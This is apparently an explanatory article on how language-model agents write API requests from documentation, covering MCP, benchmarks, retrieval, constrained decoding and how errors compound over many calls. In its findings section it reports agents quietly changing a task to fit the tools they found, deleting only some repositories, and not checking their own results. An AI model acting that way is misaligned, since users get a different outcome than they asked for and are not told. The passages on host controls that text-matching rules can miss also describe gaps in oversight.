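# Agents that write their own API calls from documentation: accuracy, error recovery and execution without human approval

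## How an agent turns API documentation into a request

A language model on its own produces only text, so it has to work through other software to refund a customer or shut down a server. Most software accepts requests from other programs through an application programming interface (API). Programmers used to read API documentation and write the requests themselves, but language-model agents now do both. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and seeing the result before choosing the next. The host is the application, such as a coding assistant, that runs the model and forwards its calls. Hosts often send these calls to a live system without human review, so an agent that misreads the documentation can wrongly change someone's data.

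### What a request contains

Most web APIs use HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages. An HTTP request starts with a method, such as GET or DELETE, and an address. A method and an address together form an endpoint. For example, `GET /users` might list a company's users, and `DELETE /users/17` might remove one of them. Inputs can go in four places. Path parameters are part of the address, like the 17 in `/users/17`. Query parameters follow a question mark, as in `/users?id=17`. Headers are named lines that come before the content, and the body is the content, usually in the structured text format JSON. A generated call is a request in which a model wrote the endpoint and the inputs (the arguments).

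The server replies with a three-digit status code and often a body. Codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 400s mean a fault in the request (such as 404 for something that does not exist), and those in the 500s mean a fault on the server. *HTTP Semantics*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines the methods and codes.

A request's HTTP method gives a first guess at whether the request only reads data or could do damage by changing it. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) classes GET as read-only, POST, PUT and PATCH as mutating, and DELETE as destructive. This can overstate the risk, because many services accept searches by POST, and according to a draft IETF standard, an outsider who sees such a request cannot tell that it is a harmless query. It can also understate the risk, because services built on the query language GraphQL usually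 take both reads and deletions as POST requests to a single address, so a deletion would be classed as mutating rather than destructive.

Most services also require an access token, a secret string that the caller sends with the request, typically in the Authorization header. A token's credential scope is the set of operations it permits. A server that receives a valid token cannot determine whether a person or a model wrote the rest of the request.

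API documentation is usually prose written for people, but many services also have an OpenAPI specification, a machine-readable description of the endpoints, parameters and responses. The fragment below, condensed from an example in the OpenAPI Initiative's *Parameters and Payload of an Operation*, describes how to set one square in a game of tic-tac-toe.

```yaml
/board/{row}/{column}:
  parameters:
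    - in: path
      name: row
      required: true
      schema: {type: integer, minimum: 1, maximum: 3}
    - in: path
      name: column
      required: true
      schema: {type: integer, minimum: 1, maximum: 3}
  put:
    summary: Set a single board square
    requestBody:
      content:
        application/json:
          schema: {enum: [".", "X", "O"], type: string}
      required: true
```

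A request that fits it, and puts an X in the right-hand square of the middle row, looks like this:

```http
PUT /board/2/3 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.example.com
Authorization: Bearer [access token]
Content-Type: application/json

"X"
```

The types, the limits of 1 and 3, the required fields and the list of allowed strings make up the schema, the part of the specification that a program can check. A program can reject row 4 or the letter Z without knowing anything about the game. The fragment has nothing that corresponds to the Authorization line because OpenAPI does not let authors list that header among ordinary parameters; Swagger's *Describing Parameters* directs them to a separate part of the specification for it.

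### The loop, step by step

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The host sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. A tool is an operation that the host offers, with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. The model replies in prose or with a structured request containing a tool's name and a JSON object of arguments. If the reply is a request, the host runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.

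The model first needs the documentation. The simplest method is for the host to paste every tool definition into the prompt, but a large service has too many to fit. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured the limit with tools for Alibaba Cloud's own products. The 200,000-token context window of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, held 125 of them, and the million-token window of Gemini 3 Flash held 774. (Tokens here are the word fragments that models process, not access tokens.) One Alibaba security product needs more than 900 tools. Alternatively, the model can search for the tools it needs. Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *TheMCPCompany*, built a simulated software company with 18,505 tools and gave the agent two, one to search the catalogue and one to run the tools it found. An agent with web access can also read the documentation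 page itself.

The model next chooses an endpoint, with little information besides names and descriptions. Some tools are similar, and the simulated company has one for messaging a room and another for messaging an individual. The user's words also don't always resemble the name of the right tool. For example, a request to fix a broken app may call for a tool that lists managed identities, which are accounts that Microsoft's Azure cloud assigns to programs.

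Then the model fills in the arguments. Some values are in the user's message and some are in earlier responses. If a value is in neither, the model can ask for it, look it up or guess. Mastouri and colleagues traced the instruction "Create a bug card in Trello" from end to end. Trello, a project-management service, requires the list the card belongs on, which the instruction doesn't specify. Cloud services require much more information. To create a virtual machine on Azure, an agent must first create the disk, the network interface and other parts, then pass their identifiers correctly to later requests. Some Azure tools in the simulated company take as many as 39 arguments.

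In the Trello trace, the model picked a card-creation tool and wrote the arguments. A small server program then read the API key from a local settings file, attached it and sent `POST /1/cards` to Trello, so the model never handled the key. Whoever built the host decides whether a call pauses before the request is sent. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* describes a helper that runs tools automatically when the model calls them. Developers who want a person to approve calls have to write their own loop for running the tools.

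The API's response comes back as text, and the model either writes another request or finishes. In Anthropic's version, the loop continues while each of the model's replies ends in a request for a tool that the host runs. It exits when the model completes an answer, reaches a length limit, produces a preset stop phrase or refuses. None of these conditions depends on the state of Trello, so an agent can stop with the card missing or with three copies of it.

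### MCP and the web APIs beneath it

Developers once supplied tool definitions by writing a separate adapter for each pairing of host and service, so M hosts and N services needed roughly M × N adapters. A shared protocol reduces that to M + N, because each host and each service needs only one adapter. The usual choice is now the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The service's side runs an MCP server, and the host contains a client for each server it connects to. The client sends `tools/list` and receives the tools' names, descriptions and input schemas. After the model picks a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments.

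The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires servers to validate inputs and control access, but only recommends that a person be able to refuse calls. Servers may label their tools, for instance as read-only, but hosts must treat these labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads across its main development kits when it released this version in July. The release also moved tool names into an HTTP header, so a gateway between host and server can refuse a call by name without reading the request body.

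MCP mostly sits on top of existing web APIs rather than replacing them, but the best-known figure for this comes from a selective sample. Mastouri and colleagues traced each tool in 114 official MCP servers to the first outside service its code contacted. In 87 servers every tool led to the vendor's REST API, and in 14 more some tools did, for a combined 88.6%. They had drawn these servers from the July 2025 catalogue, keeping only those whose vendors publish a REST API and whose projects had at least ten stars on GitHub. *HarnessAPI* (Jose, 2026) wrongly applies the figure to MCP servers in general. The 101 REST-backed servers make up 36% of the catalogue's 279 working repositories. If every server that the filters removed despite a published API were also a wrapper, the share would be about 54%. It could be higher only if some servers wrap APIs that their vendors have not documented.

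The finding about how these servers work is better supported. Of the 87 fully REST-backed servers, 80 only translate the arguments, send the request and return the response. So for most of the tools in the sample, a tool call can do whatever the underlying web request can do.

Hand-built MCP servers add selection, because their developers choose which of an API's operations to offer as tools. GitHub's API has over 600 operations, but its MCP server has 51 tools. Across 42 servers whose vendors publish an OpenAPI specification, the median server offered 19% of the available operations. Only 6.6% of DELETE operations had a corresponding tool, compared with 19.4% of GET operations.

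### Three routes to the same endpoint

Suppose an agent has to place that X in row 2, column 3. If a developer has written a tool for this, perhaps called `set_square`, the model supplies the row, the column and the mark. The host receives the tool's name and each value separately before anything leaves the machine. It can check the values against the schema, hold the call for a person to approve, or withhold the tool from the model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule that denies a whole tool hides it from the model, and the host enforces such rules regardless of the prompt. The developer can also write checks that a schema can't express, such as whether it is X's turn.

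A program can instead generate the tool from the OpenAPI specification. The generator that Mastouri and colleagues built turns each operation into a function that validates the inputs, adds the credentials and sends the request. The Alibaba gateway also makes one tool per operation. The host can still run the same checks on names and types, but no developer decides which operations an agent ought to have, so DELETE operations are included along with GET unless somebody adds a filter. The fuller version of Mastouri and colleagues' generator has a filter based on what hand-built servers tend to leave out, but it removes a deletion only if every other label on the operation also belongs to a commonly omitted category, such as settings or user management. Mistakes in the specification also carry over into the tools, and about a quarter of the generated tools that Mastouri and colleagues tried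 did not work before repairs.

The remaining route is for the model to write code or a shell command that sends the request directly:

```sh
curl -X PUT -H 'Content-Type: application/json' \
  -d '"X"' https://api.example.com/board/2/3
```

This route needs only a page of prose documentation, not a ready-made tool, which explains much of its appeal. Anthropic has also trained Claude on the exact format of its shell tool and reports that the model uses it more reliably than a custom tool for the same job. Of the three routes, this is the hardest for the host to inspect, because the shell tool takes a single string argument and its schema accepts any string. Rules that match text catch some commands, but a rule that matches an address only straight after `curl` misses the command above, where the options come first. A request inside a Python script may not appear in the command at all. Hosts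 can also restrict network access. Claude Code, for example, can route shell traffic, including traffic from scripts and subprocesses, through a proxy that admits only approved domains. This limits which services the agent can reach, but it does not distinguish reading a record from deleting it, since both requests go to the same domain. The command also needs an access token, so the agent works with whatever credentials its files and settings contain.

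### Valid, correct, authorized

An agent using any of these methods can generate a call with errors that need different checks. For example, the user of the tic-tac-toe service might ask for an X in the top right corner, which is row 1, column 3.

The schema alone shows that `PUT /board/1/4` is invalid, so a host or server that uses the schema can stop the call before it has any effect. Servers built with Jose's framework, for example, return status 422 for such input without starting the operation.

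The request `PUT /board/3/1` is valid, but the model has swapped the row and column. Both values are within their limits, so the server marks the bottom left corner and reports success. The server receives only the request, not the user's sentence, so it can't detect the mistake. Catching it requires checking the result. In their own tests, Mastouri and colleagues counted a write as successful only if the service accepted it and a follow-up query then showed the intended change.

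If the agent correctly sends `PUT /board/1/3` with an X when the opponent's O already occupies that corner, the call puts an X where the user wanted one but also erases the O, which nobody agreed to. Every automatic check passes, because the fragment contains no rule against overwriting and the token covers the endpoint. Whether the call was authorized depends on what the user meant to allow and on whose piece it was, and the request contains neither fact.

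## Writing one correct call

A model can write an API request from memory of its training data or from documentation that the host puts in the prompt. Models from 2023 and 2024 often invented endpoints when they worked from memory. An invented endpoint usually does little harm, because the server returns a 404 and changes nothing. A call to a real but wrong endpoint is more dangerous, because the server may carry it out. This difference matters when judging remedies, because some of them replace some invented calls with real but wrong ones.

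### Gorilla and invented calls

*Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on 1,645 calls that load machine-learning models from the public collections Hugging Face, Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub. These are Python function calls rather than web requests, but they pose a similar problem because the language model has to pick one of many similar options and spell it exactly. GPT-4 wrote ten user requests for each call and was instructed not to reveal the API's name.

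A program scored the answers without running them. It parsed each one into a syntax tree, which represents code as nested parts, and searched the collection for a match. For `torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)`, it compared the function, the repository and the model's name, and ignored the optional `pretrained` argument. A call that matched nothing in the collection counted as invented, while a real call that didn't fit the request counted as an ordinary error.

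Without documentation, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 39% of Torch Hub calls right and invented 37%. Patil and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on pairs of requests and correct calls. For one version, they added the relevant documentation to every training prompt so that the model would learn to take the answer from it. When given the right page, this version got 67% of calls right on Torch Hub and 91% on Hugging Face, but it got none right without a page. Its calls also changed when the documentation did. For example, when the page named a newer variant of an image model, the call used that variant. Patil and colleagues showed this with examples and did not measure how often it worked.

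These results depended on finding the right page. When a keyword search chose the page for GPT-4, invented calls on Torch Hub fell from 37% to 11%, but ordinary errors rose from 25% to 53% and accuracy fell slightly, to 35%. GPT-4 was probably copying real calls from pages about the wrong model. With the correct page, its accuracy was 66% and it invented almost no calls.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* later applied syntax-tree scoring to function calls in several programming languages. Web requests are harder to score this way because their inputs are spread over several places and a programmer can write the same request in many forms.

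### WAPIIBench and requests from memory

*Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) introduces WAPIIBench, a benchmark for web requests. Its 395 tasks cover every endpoint of four real APIs: 174 for the chat service Slack, 167 for the project-management service Asana, 37 for Google Calendar and 17 for Google Sheets. Only 17 tasks are DELETE requests. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context window could fit Slack's 20,000-line specification, drafted the tasks and their answers. Automated checks caught nine drafts that contradicted the specification. The researchers then read all 395 and corrected problems in 58.

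One Asana task is to save project 778899 as a template called "New Project Template" and make it public to its team. The model sees the name of the API, the task as a comment, and the start of a JavaScript program that uses Axios, a popular library for sending HTTP requests. A correct completion looks like this:

```js
axios.post(
  'https://app.asana.com/api/1.0/projects/778899/saveAsTemplate',
  { data: { name: 'New Project Template', public: true } },
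  { headers: { Authorization: 'Bearer [access token]' } }
);
```

The benchmark runs the model's code in an environment that intercepts the request before it leaves the machine. It records the method, the address and every argument, and compares them with the stored answer. Spacing and quotation marks therefore do not affect the result, but one missing or extra argument makes the whole call incorrect. The benchmark separately checks the endpoint against the OpenAPI specification to distinguish one that is unsuitable from one that does not exist.

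Each task comes in two forms. In full completion, the code stops after `axios.` and the model has to choose the endpoint as well as the arguments. In argument completion, the code already contains the correct method and address, and only the arguments are missing.

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark with 24 open models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Without documentation, the open models averaged 13% on full completion. The best of them, Code Llama 70B, reached 30%, and GPT-4o reached 58%. On average, the open models invented 31% of their endpoints, and GPT-4o invented 15%. The 13% average excludes seven open models that produced no runnable code because they could not continue the starter code in valid syntax. Counting them as zero lowers the average to 9%.

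On argument completion, the open models averaged 26%, and 39% of their calls contained at least one argument that the specification does not define. GPT-4o scored 77% on this part in 2025 and 59% in the rerun. Maninger and colleagues attribute small differences between the two papers to adjustments in the prompt and the scoring program, but 18 points is a large difference. It makes GPT-4o's score hard to interpret, and it is a reason not to read much into a ten-point gap between two models.

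Most errors were about the interface rather than the user's request. In the full-completion rerun, GPT-4o supplied the right value 97% of the time once it had the right argument name. The open models also chose well among GET, POST and the other methods, where there are few options. They did worse on addresses and argument names, which they had to recall exactly.

Maninger and colleagues withheld the documentation on purpose to test what the models remembered, so this result is to be expected. Slack's specification alone takes about 126,000 tokens, more than most of the tested models could fit in their context windows. The open models in the rerun were also base models, which lack the instruction-following training that chat assistants and agents receive. The 13% is therefore not an estimate of how often an agent with documentation gets a call right today.

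A model's recall of an interface also depends on how public the interface is. In *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models on 200 code snippets from a Huawei project. Of the generated calls, 13% contained something invented when the code called a third-party library, compared with 85% when it called the project's own functions, which no public training data described. A company's internal web API is probably more like those functions than like Slack's public API.

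### Results for newer models

The 2026 rerun still used models from 2023 and 2024. The closest results for current models come from a different kind of test. Postman's *APIFlow-Bench 1.0 Leaderboard* covers 19 models working as agents on 82 short REST API tasks that Postman classes as hard. The models passed 93.1% of 7,790 trials, ranging from 74.4% for GPT-5.4 mini to 97.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. Postman also reports a 92.0% pass rate on 90 tasks of medium difficulty. Results fall when an agent has to complete many such tasks in a row, with the best model passing 74.5% of Postman's 15-task chains.

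These figures are not comparable to WAPIIBench's 58%, because the agents could try again. They averaged between 10 and 19 tool calls per trial on the hard tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 received at least one error response in 136 of its 410 trials and passed 128 of those. Some tasks test recovery from errors, so the number of error responses doesn't measure how often the model's first request was right either. The leaderboard does support the conclusion that a current agent usually completes a small API task when it can see the responses and correct itself.

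This success may still not come from memory. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested coding agents on Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Claude Opus 5 completed 58 of 63 runs but scored only 35% on "Rails API recall", the highest of any model. Claude Fable 5 completed 57 and scored 33% on recall. The post does not explain how the team calculated recall, and Rails is a programming library rather than a web API. But if the score measures what its name suggests, the best models of August 2026 can complete about nine runs in ten while remembering about a third of the interface, presumably because they look up the rest.

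### Retrieving the endpoint's documentation

When a specification is too long for the prompt, the host can search it and insert only the relevant parts, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Maninger and colleagues added this to WAPIIBench in 2026. They split each specification into one entry per endpoint, because a parameter's description means little apart from its endpoint. A small model converted the task and each entry into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. The program then copied the five entries nearest to the task into the prompt. The correct endpoint ranked first for 76% of tasks and in the top five for 95%.

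For the Asana task, the useful entry would look roughly like this in their format, where a question mark means that a parameter is optional:

```ts
// POST /projects/{project_gid}/saveAsTemplate
// Create a project template from a project
type SaveAsTemplateRequest = {
  path:   { project_gid: string }
  query:  { opt_pretty?: boolean }
  body:   { data: { name: string, public: boolean,
                    team?: string, workspace?: string } }
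  header: { Authorization?: string }
}
```

The model no longer has to remember that the address ends in `saveAsTemplate` or that the flag is called `public`. It can copy both from the entry and take the values from the task. But the entry also lists `team`, `workspace` and `opt_pretty`, which the task doesn't need. `opt_pretty` makes Asana's responses easier for a person to read. Every Asana endpoint accepts it, so it appears in each retrieved entry, and the models often used it even though the prompt told them not to include unnecessary parameters.

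On full completion, retrieval raised the average share of correct calls from 13% to 22%. Averaging each model's relative change gives a much larger increase, 113%, because this method gives great weight to weak models. The smallest StarCoder model, for example, went from 3% to 22%, which counts as a gain of 562%. Retrieval also reduced invented endpoints by 82%.

GPT-4o's share of correct calls rose from 58% to 66%. It chose the right endpoint for 94% of tasks, up from 73%, and invented an endpoint for only 1%. GPT-4o mini also improved at choosing the right endpoint, from 49% to 91%, but its share of correct calls fell from 39% to 37%, partly because it gave wrong values to correctly named arguments more often.

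When the code already contained the endpoint, retrieval lowered correctness by 3% on average. The models no longer needed help finding the endpoint, which was retrieval's main benefit, but retrieval still led them to add unnecessary parameters. With retrieval, these rose from 1% to 6% of GPT-4o's arguments and from 6% to 19% of StarCoder2 15B's.

How much this matters depends on the parameter. WAPIIBench marks a call with a stray `opt_pretty` as incorrect, although the project would still become the right template. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark that runs agents against sandboxed copies of Slack, Google Calendar and two other services, instead scores the difference between the service's data before and after. Under that scoring, `opt_pretty` would make no difference because it only affects formatting. A needless `team` might, because it could attach the template to the wrong group of people.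 WAPIIBench's totals count both errors the same way, so the 3% loss is a poor measure of practical harm.

Small models can also get a call wrong when the correct entry is in the prompt. Chen and colleagues listed the valid functions in the prompt for the Huawei project's own code, and 44% of the generated calls still contained something invented. This is one reason to control what the model can write.

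### Masking the tokens that break the specification

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software that runs the model picks one. Constrained decoding inserts a check between these two operations. Let $p_j$ be the probability of token $t_j$. The checker sets $m_j$ to 1 if the text so far, followed by $t_j$, could still become a call that the specification allows. Otherwise it sets $m_j$ to 0. The software then picks from the adjusted probabilities

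$$p'_j = \frac{m_j\,p_j}{\sum_k m_k\,p_k}$$

A list of ones and zeros, called a mask, sets the probability of any token that would break the specification to zero. The remaining tokens keep their odds relative to each other. Neither the model nor the prompt has to change.

Maninger and colleagues built the mask by writing a program that translates an OpenAPI specification into regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. These patterns allow only the addresses that are valid for the chosen method, the parameters that are valid for that address, and values of the type each parameter requires.

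1. After `axios.`, the mask blocks `patch`, because none of the Asana endpoints in the benchmark uses that method. The model writes `post`.
2. After `post(`, only addresses that accept POST remain possible. Suppose the model has written `/projects/778899/` and now gives a probability of 50% to `templates`, 20% to `saveAsTemplate`, 10% to `duplicate` and the rest to other endings that do not exist. (A real model would split these words into several tokens, but the logic is the same.) The mask removes everything except `saveAsTemplate` and `duplicate`, whose probabilities become 67% and 33%.
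3. In the body, the mask admits only parameters that this endpoint defines, each at most once. It accepts only a true-or-false value, or a variable, for `public`, and it blocks the closing bracket until both `name` and `public` are there.
4. When the statement ends, the mask switches off and the model writes freely again.

In this example the mask turned an invented address into the right one. If the model had instead given 20% to `duplicate` and 10% to `saveAsTemplate`, the same mask would have made copying the project the most likely outcome, because it only rules out endings that don't exist and doesn't take into account what the user wants.

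In a Java example from Chen and colleagues, Code Llama 7B had to call `willReact` but wrote `getReact`, which does not exist. Their method uses a mask that allows only tokens that continue a valid name, based on a prefix tree in which each path from the root spells out one valid name token by token. The mask alone would not have corrected this error. The valid names included `getCurrentActivity`, so the model could still have begun with `get`, its most probable token, and the mask would then have forced it into a real but irrelevant function. The method therefore also adds information about the project to the prompt, to make the right name more probable. Across six models, the share of calls containing something invented was on average 74% lower with the full method than with retrieval.

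### What the mask gained

In the tests by Maninger and colleagues, constrained decoding reduced invented endpoints and arguments to zero for every model. It also raised correctness, with relative gains averaging 209% on full completion and 143% on argument completion. The 16 models that could write runnable code both with and without constrained decoding went from about 12% correct to about 32% on full completion. Some models that had produced no runnable code also got some calls right, because constrained decoding forced them to use valid syntax.

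The table gives the share of correct calls on full completion for six of the models. A dash means the team could not apply the mask.

| Model | No help | Retrieval | Mask | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 18% | 4% | 28% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 17% | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 17% | 24% | 46% | 67% |
| Code Llama 70B | 30% | 42% | 50% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39% | 37% | – | – |
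| GPT-4o | 58% | 66% | – | – |

With both methods, DeepSeek-Coder 33B overtook GPT-4o with retrieval. But Code Llama 13B did much worse with retrieval than without it, whether or not it had the mask. Maninger and colleagues found no pattern in model family or size that predicts which models benefit, so a developer would have to test the particular model.

Results for Code Llama 70B suggest why the two methods complement each other. Without either, 59% of its runnable calls used the right endpoint, 27% used an invented one, and 14% used a real but wrong one. The mask removed the invented endpoints and raised the share of right ones to 71%, but it also doubled the share of real but wrong ones to 29%. With retrieval instead of the mask, 89% of the endpoints were right and only about 7% were real but wrong. The mask did more than retrieval for the arguments, however, raising argument completion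 from 26% to 57% across all the open models. Adding retrieval to the mask lowered argument completion again, as the needless parameters returned.

The result also matters for safety, because a developer who applies the mask alone to a model like Code Llama 70B would see the 404 errors disappear, but the number of requests that do something unintended could rise. WAPIIBench cannot measure these effects because it never sends requests to a server.

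The mask also had drawbacks. It reduced the share of runnable code, for example from 98% to 85% on argument completion, possibly because it pushes a model towards text that the model would rarely write. It also slowed generation from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10 because the prototype was unoptimised. Other systems compute much of the mask in advance and run at almost full speed.

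### Who can apply a mask

The checker has to run after the model calculates the token probabilities and before a token is chosen. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can add it there. Customers of a hosted model receive the text after all the tokens have been chosen, which is why the table has no masked results for GPT-4o. They can use constrained decoding only if the provider runs the checker and accepts their schema.

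Whether a mask can enforce an API's schema depends on how the agent sends its requests. A mask can enforce the schema of a tool made for a single endpoint, but a shell tool accepts any string, so a mask built from its schema would block nothing. A mask for code has to recognise the start of a request. Maninger and colleagues' mask switches on at the text `axios.`, so it would not switch on for the same request written with `curl` or Python. It also can't constrain a value that the program calculated earlier and stored in a variable.

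### Tasks from real repositories

WAPIIBench covers every endpoint equally, including obscure ones, and its tasks use placeholder names like "New Project Template". To check the results on more ordinary code, Maninger and colleagues searched GitHub for JavaScript files that use Axios and found 277. Most were unusable, for instance because the code didn't show the server's address or the API had no specification. The remaining 18 files yielded 28 tasks for 11 APIs, including those of GitHub, YouTube and Telegram. For each task, the model received the file up to the request, without any addresses, keys or similar calls that would reveal the answer.

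The open models did far better here without any help, averaging 47% on full completion and 55% on argument completion. Maninger and colleagues suggest that the models did better because these are common uses of popular APIs, which the training data would contain. Even so, 29% of the endpoints the models wrote did not exist.

Retrieval made almost no difference to correctness on this set. The mask raised correctness by 69% on full completion, though 6 of 23 models got worse, and by 18% on argument completion, where 3 got worse. With only 28 tasks, each one accounts for 3.6 percentage points. Several tasks need no arguments outside the address, so for argument completion on these, the model only had to close the bracket.

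The 74% average gain on full completion from using both methods is particularly misleading because it comes from three models that rarely wrote working code without them. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B rose from 7% to 68%, Llama 3.1 8B from 11% to 57%, and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B from 18% to 61%. Of the 19 models that got any answers right without the methods, nine lost accuracy, five stayed the same and five gained, so the median change was zero. The best score with both methods was 71%, which Code Llama 70B reached without either. The evidence that these methods help a competent model is therefore weak for popular APIs, but it is stronger for unfamiliar endpoints, which the 395 tasks represent better.

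### Valid calls that are still wrong

A mask guarantees only that calls follow the rules encoded in its patterns. On full completion with the mask, about 80% of the generated calls ran and 28% were correct. So about half of the calls ran, used a real endpoint with permitted arguments, and were still wrong. Even when the code supplied the right endpoint, 28% of the masked calls ran with permitted arguments but were wrong.

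The Asana task has room for several such mistakes. The following call matches the specification in every respect:

```js
axios.post(
  'https://app.asana.com/api/1.0/projects/778989/saveAsTemplate',
  { data: { name: 'New Project Template', public: false } },
  { headers: { Authorization: 'Bearer [access token]' } }
);
```

The model has swapped two digits of the project's number and made the template private. As with the swapped row and column in the tic-tac-toe example, the schema allows both values. If project 778989 exists and the token gives access to it, Asana will create a template from the wrong project. If it does not exist, the agent at least gets an error.

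Some of these gaps could be narrowed. Maninger and colleagues checked the types of values but not the ranges or formats that a schema can also specify, such as a number between 0 and 100 or a valid email address. They say that a mask could enforce these rules at least approximately. Limits given only in prose are harder to enforce, because a program must first extract them from the text. Even a complete set of such rules would not catch the wrong project number, because the right one appears only in the user's request.

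## From one correct call to a finished task

Most tasks take several calls, so a small error rate per call can become a large one per task. If an agent gets each call right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes a task of $n$ calls with probability

$$P = p^n$$

An agent that gets each call right 98% of the time completes a 20-call task $0.98^{20} \approx 67\%$ of the time. If it notices and repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes, the chance that a call ends up right rises from $p$ to $1-(1-p)(1-r)$. Repairing half of the mistakes turns 98% into 99%, and the 20-call task then succeeds about 82% of the time. This only works for mistakes the agent can undo. If it deletes the wrong record, sending the correct call afterwards doesn't restore that record.

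The table shows the share of tasks that the formula predicts an agent will finish.

| Right per call | 5 calls | 20 calls | 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

Postman's leaderboard allows a rough check, using whole tasks instead of calls. The top pass rate on single hard tasks was 97.6%, which compounds to 69% over a chain of 15. The best actual result for a chain was 74.5%. The match may be partly luck, since the chained tasks may not be as hard as the single ones.

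### When calls are not independent

If the calls are not independent, the chance of getting every call right is still a product, $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$, but each $p_k$ is now the chance that call $k$ is right given that all the earlier ones were. These chances can differ a lot between tasks. Suppose an agent gets every call right on nine tasks in ten, but only 80% of calls right on the tenth. Its average is still 98% per call, but it finishes about 90% of 20-call tasks instead of the 67% that independence would give, because most of its mistakes fall on tasks it would have failed anyway.

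An error can also spread when later calls depend on earlier ones. The agent may reuse a wrong identifier from the third call in every later one, and it then has to trace the problem back before it can repair anything. Long conversations also give the agent more information to mix up. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for quick recipes and the search returns sponsored entries among the real results. The agent correctly lists only the real ones, but when the user asks for the fifth and seventh on the list, it fetches two sponsored recipes.

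The benchmark behind this example has 86 working functions and 300 conversations that require 3,525 calls. Its developers added complications common in commercial APIs, such as odd formatting rules, similarly named functions and advertisements in the results. They tested ten models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4. When they added one complication at a time, average accuracy per call fell from 61.9% to 55.2%. Irrelevant content lowered accuracy the most, from 59.8% to 47.0%. The paper reports these losses as 12.0% and 27.3%, apparently by dividing each drop by the lower score. Dividing by the starting score, as is usual, gives 11% and 21%.

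When complications accumulated, the reported loss averaged 34.3% and reached 63.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (If these figures were calculated the same way, the usual method would give about 26% and 39%.) The difference from the single-complication runs could come from mistakes carrying over between calls, which those runs prevented by supplying a correct history of earlier calls. But the accumulated runs also contained more complications, which would lower accuracy even if every call were independent. Separating the two causes would take a test that keeps the complications the same and changes only the history.

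### Finding one tool among thousands

In the simulated software company that Esfandiarpoor and colleagues built, agents can also fail because they must first find the right tools among 18,505. The company has 175 office tasks that involve a code repository, a chat service, a project tracker and a file server, with language models playing the coworkers. The researchers tested six models from 2025 in three setups. The agent used a text-based web browser, searched the catalogue for tools, or received the few tools the researchers had marked as sufficient for the task. The table shows the share of tasks completed and, in the last column, the share of tool calls that failed when the agent had to search.

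| Model | Browser | Tool search | Tools given | Failed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40% | 42% | 45% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31% | 39% | 48% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 39% | 47% | 11% |
| o3 | 23% | 37% | 41% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 27% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25% | 23% | 39% | 22% |

Having to search for tools lowered the share of tasks finished by about 8 percentage points on average, but by only 2 for GPT-5, the strongest model, and by 16 for the weaker GPT-5 mini. Even when given the right tools, no model finished half of the tasks.

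The search compares vectors, like the retrieval in WAPIIBench. When the query was simply the task description, the top 20 results contained only 16% of the marked tools. GPT-4.1 found 45% by writing its own queries, and it retrieved fewer than 14 tools per task on average. Agents usually split the task into parts and searched for each one. GPT-5 also used the tools it found to decide what to search for next. For example, after seeing that a tool for sending messages required a username, it searched for a tool that could look one up. GPT-4.1 often made the call first and searched for the missing tool only after an error.

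Esfandiarpoor and colleagues also examined tasks that GPT-4.1 completed when it was given the tools but failed when it had to search for them. In a third of these, the agent found a plausible tool and changed the task to fit it, for instance by posting in a channel and tagging a colleague instead of sending a direct message. In half, it found the right tools but ignored part of the instructions, for instance by deleting only some of the GitLab repositories when asked to delete them all.

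The failed-call column shows why $p$ is hard to estimate from an agent's logs. GPT-4.1 made about nine calls per task, and 30% of them failed. If any failed call had ended the task, it would have finished about 4% of tasks, but it finished 27%, so it must have recovered from many of the failures. Only 8% of GPT-5's calls failed, yet it left more than half of the tasks unfinished. A server accepts many calls that do not advance the task, so $p$ in the formula must be the chance that a call is right, which is lower than the chance that the server accepts it.

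The researchers added 17 tasks on Azure. Ten were single actions, such as tagging or deleting a resource, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each completed nine. The other seven had broader goals, such as repairing a broken app, and no model completed more than one. Accumulated call errors probably don't explain the drop, because at 90% success per action, a task would need about 18 actions in a row to bring success down to one in seven. The agents mostly failed at diagnosis. They assumed the most common cause, often a permissions problem, without testing it, and many never checked whether the app worked afterwards. When they ran out of quota in one region, they didn't try another. Seven tasks are too few to rank the models, and all six models are now more than a year old.

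### The same agents with tools and with files

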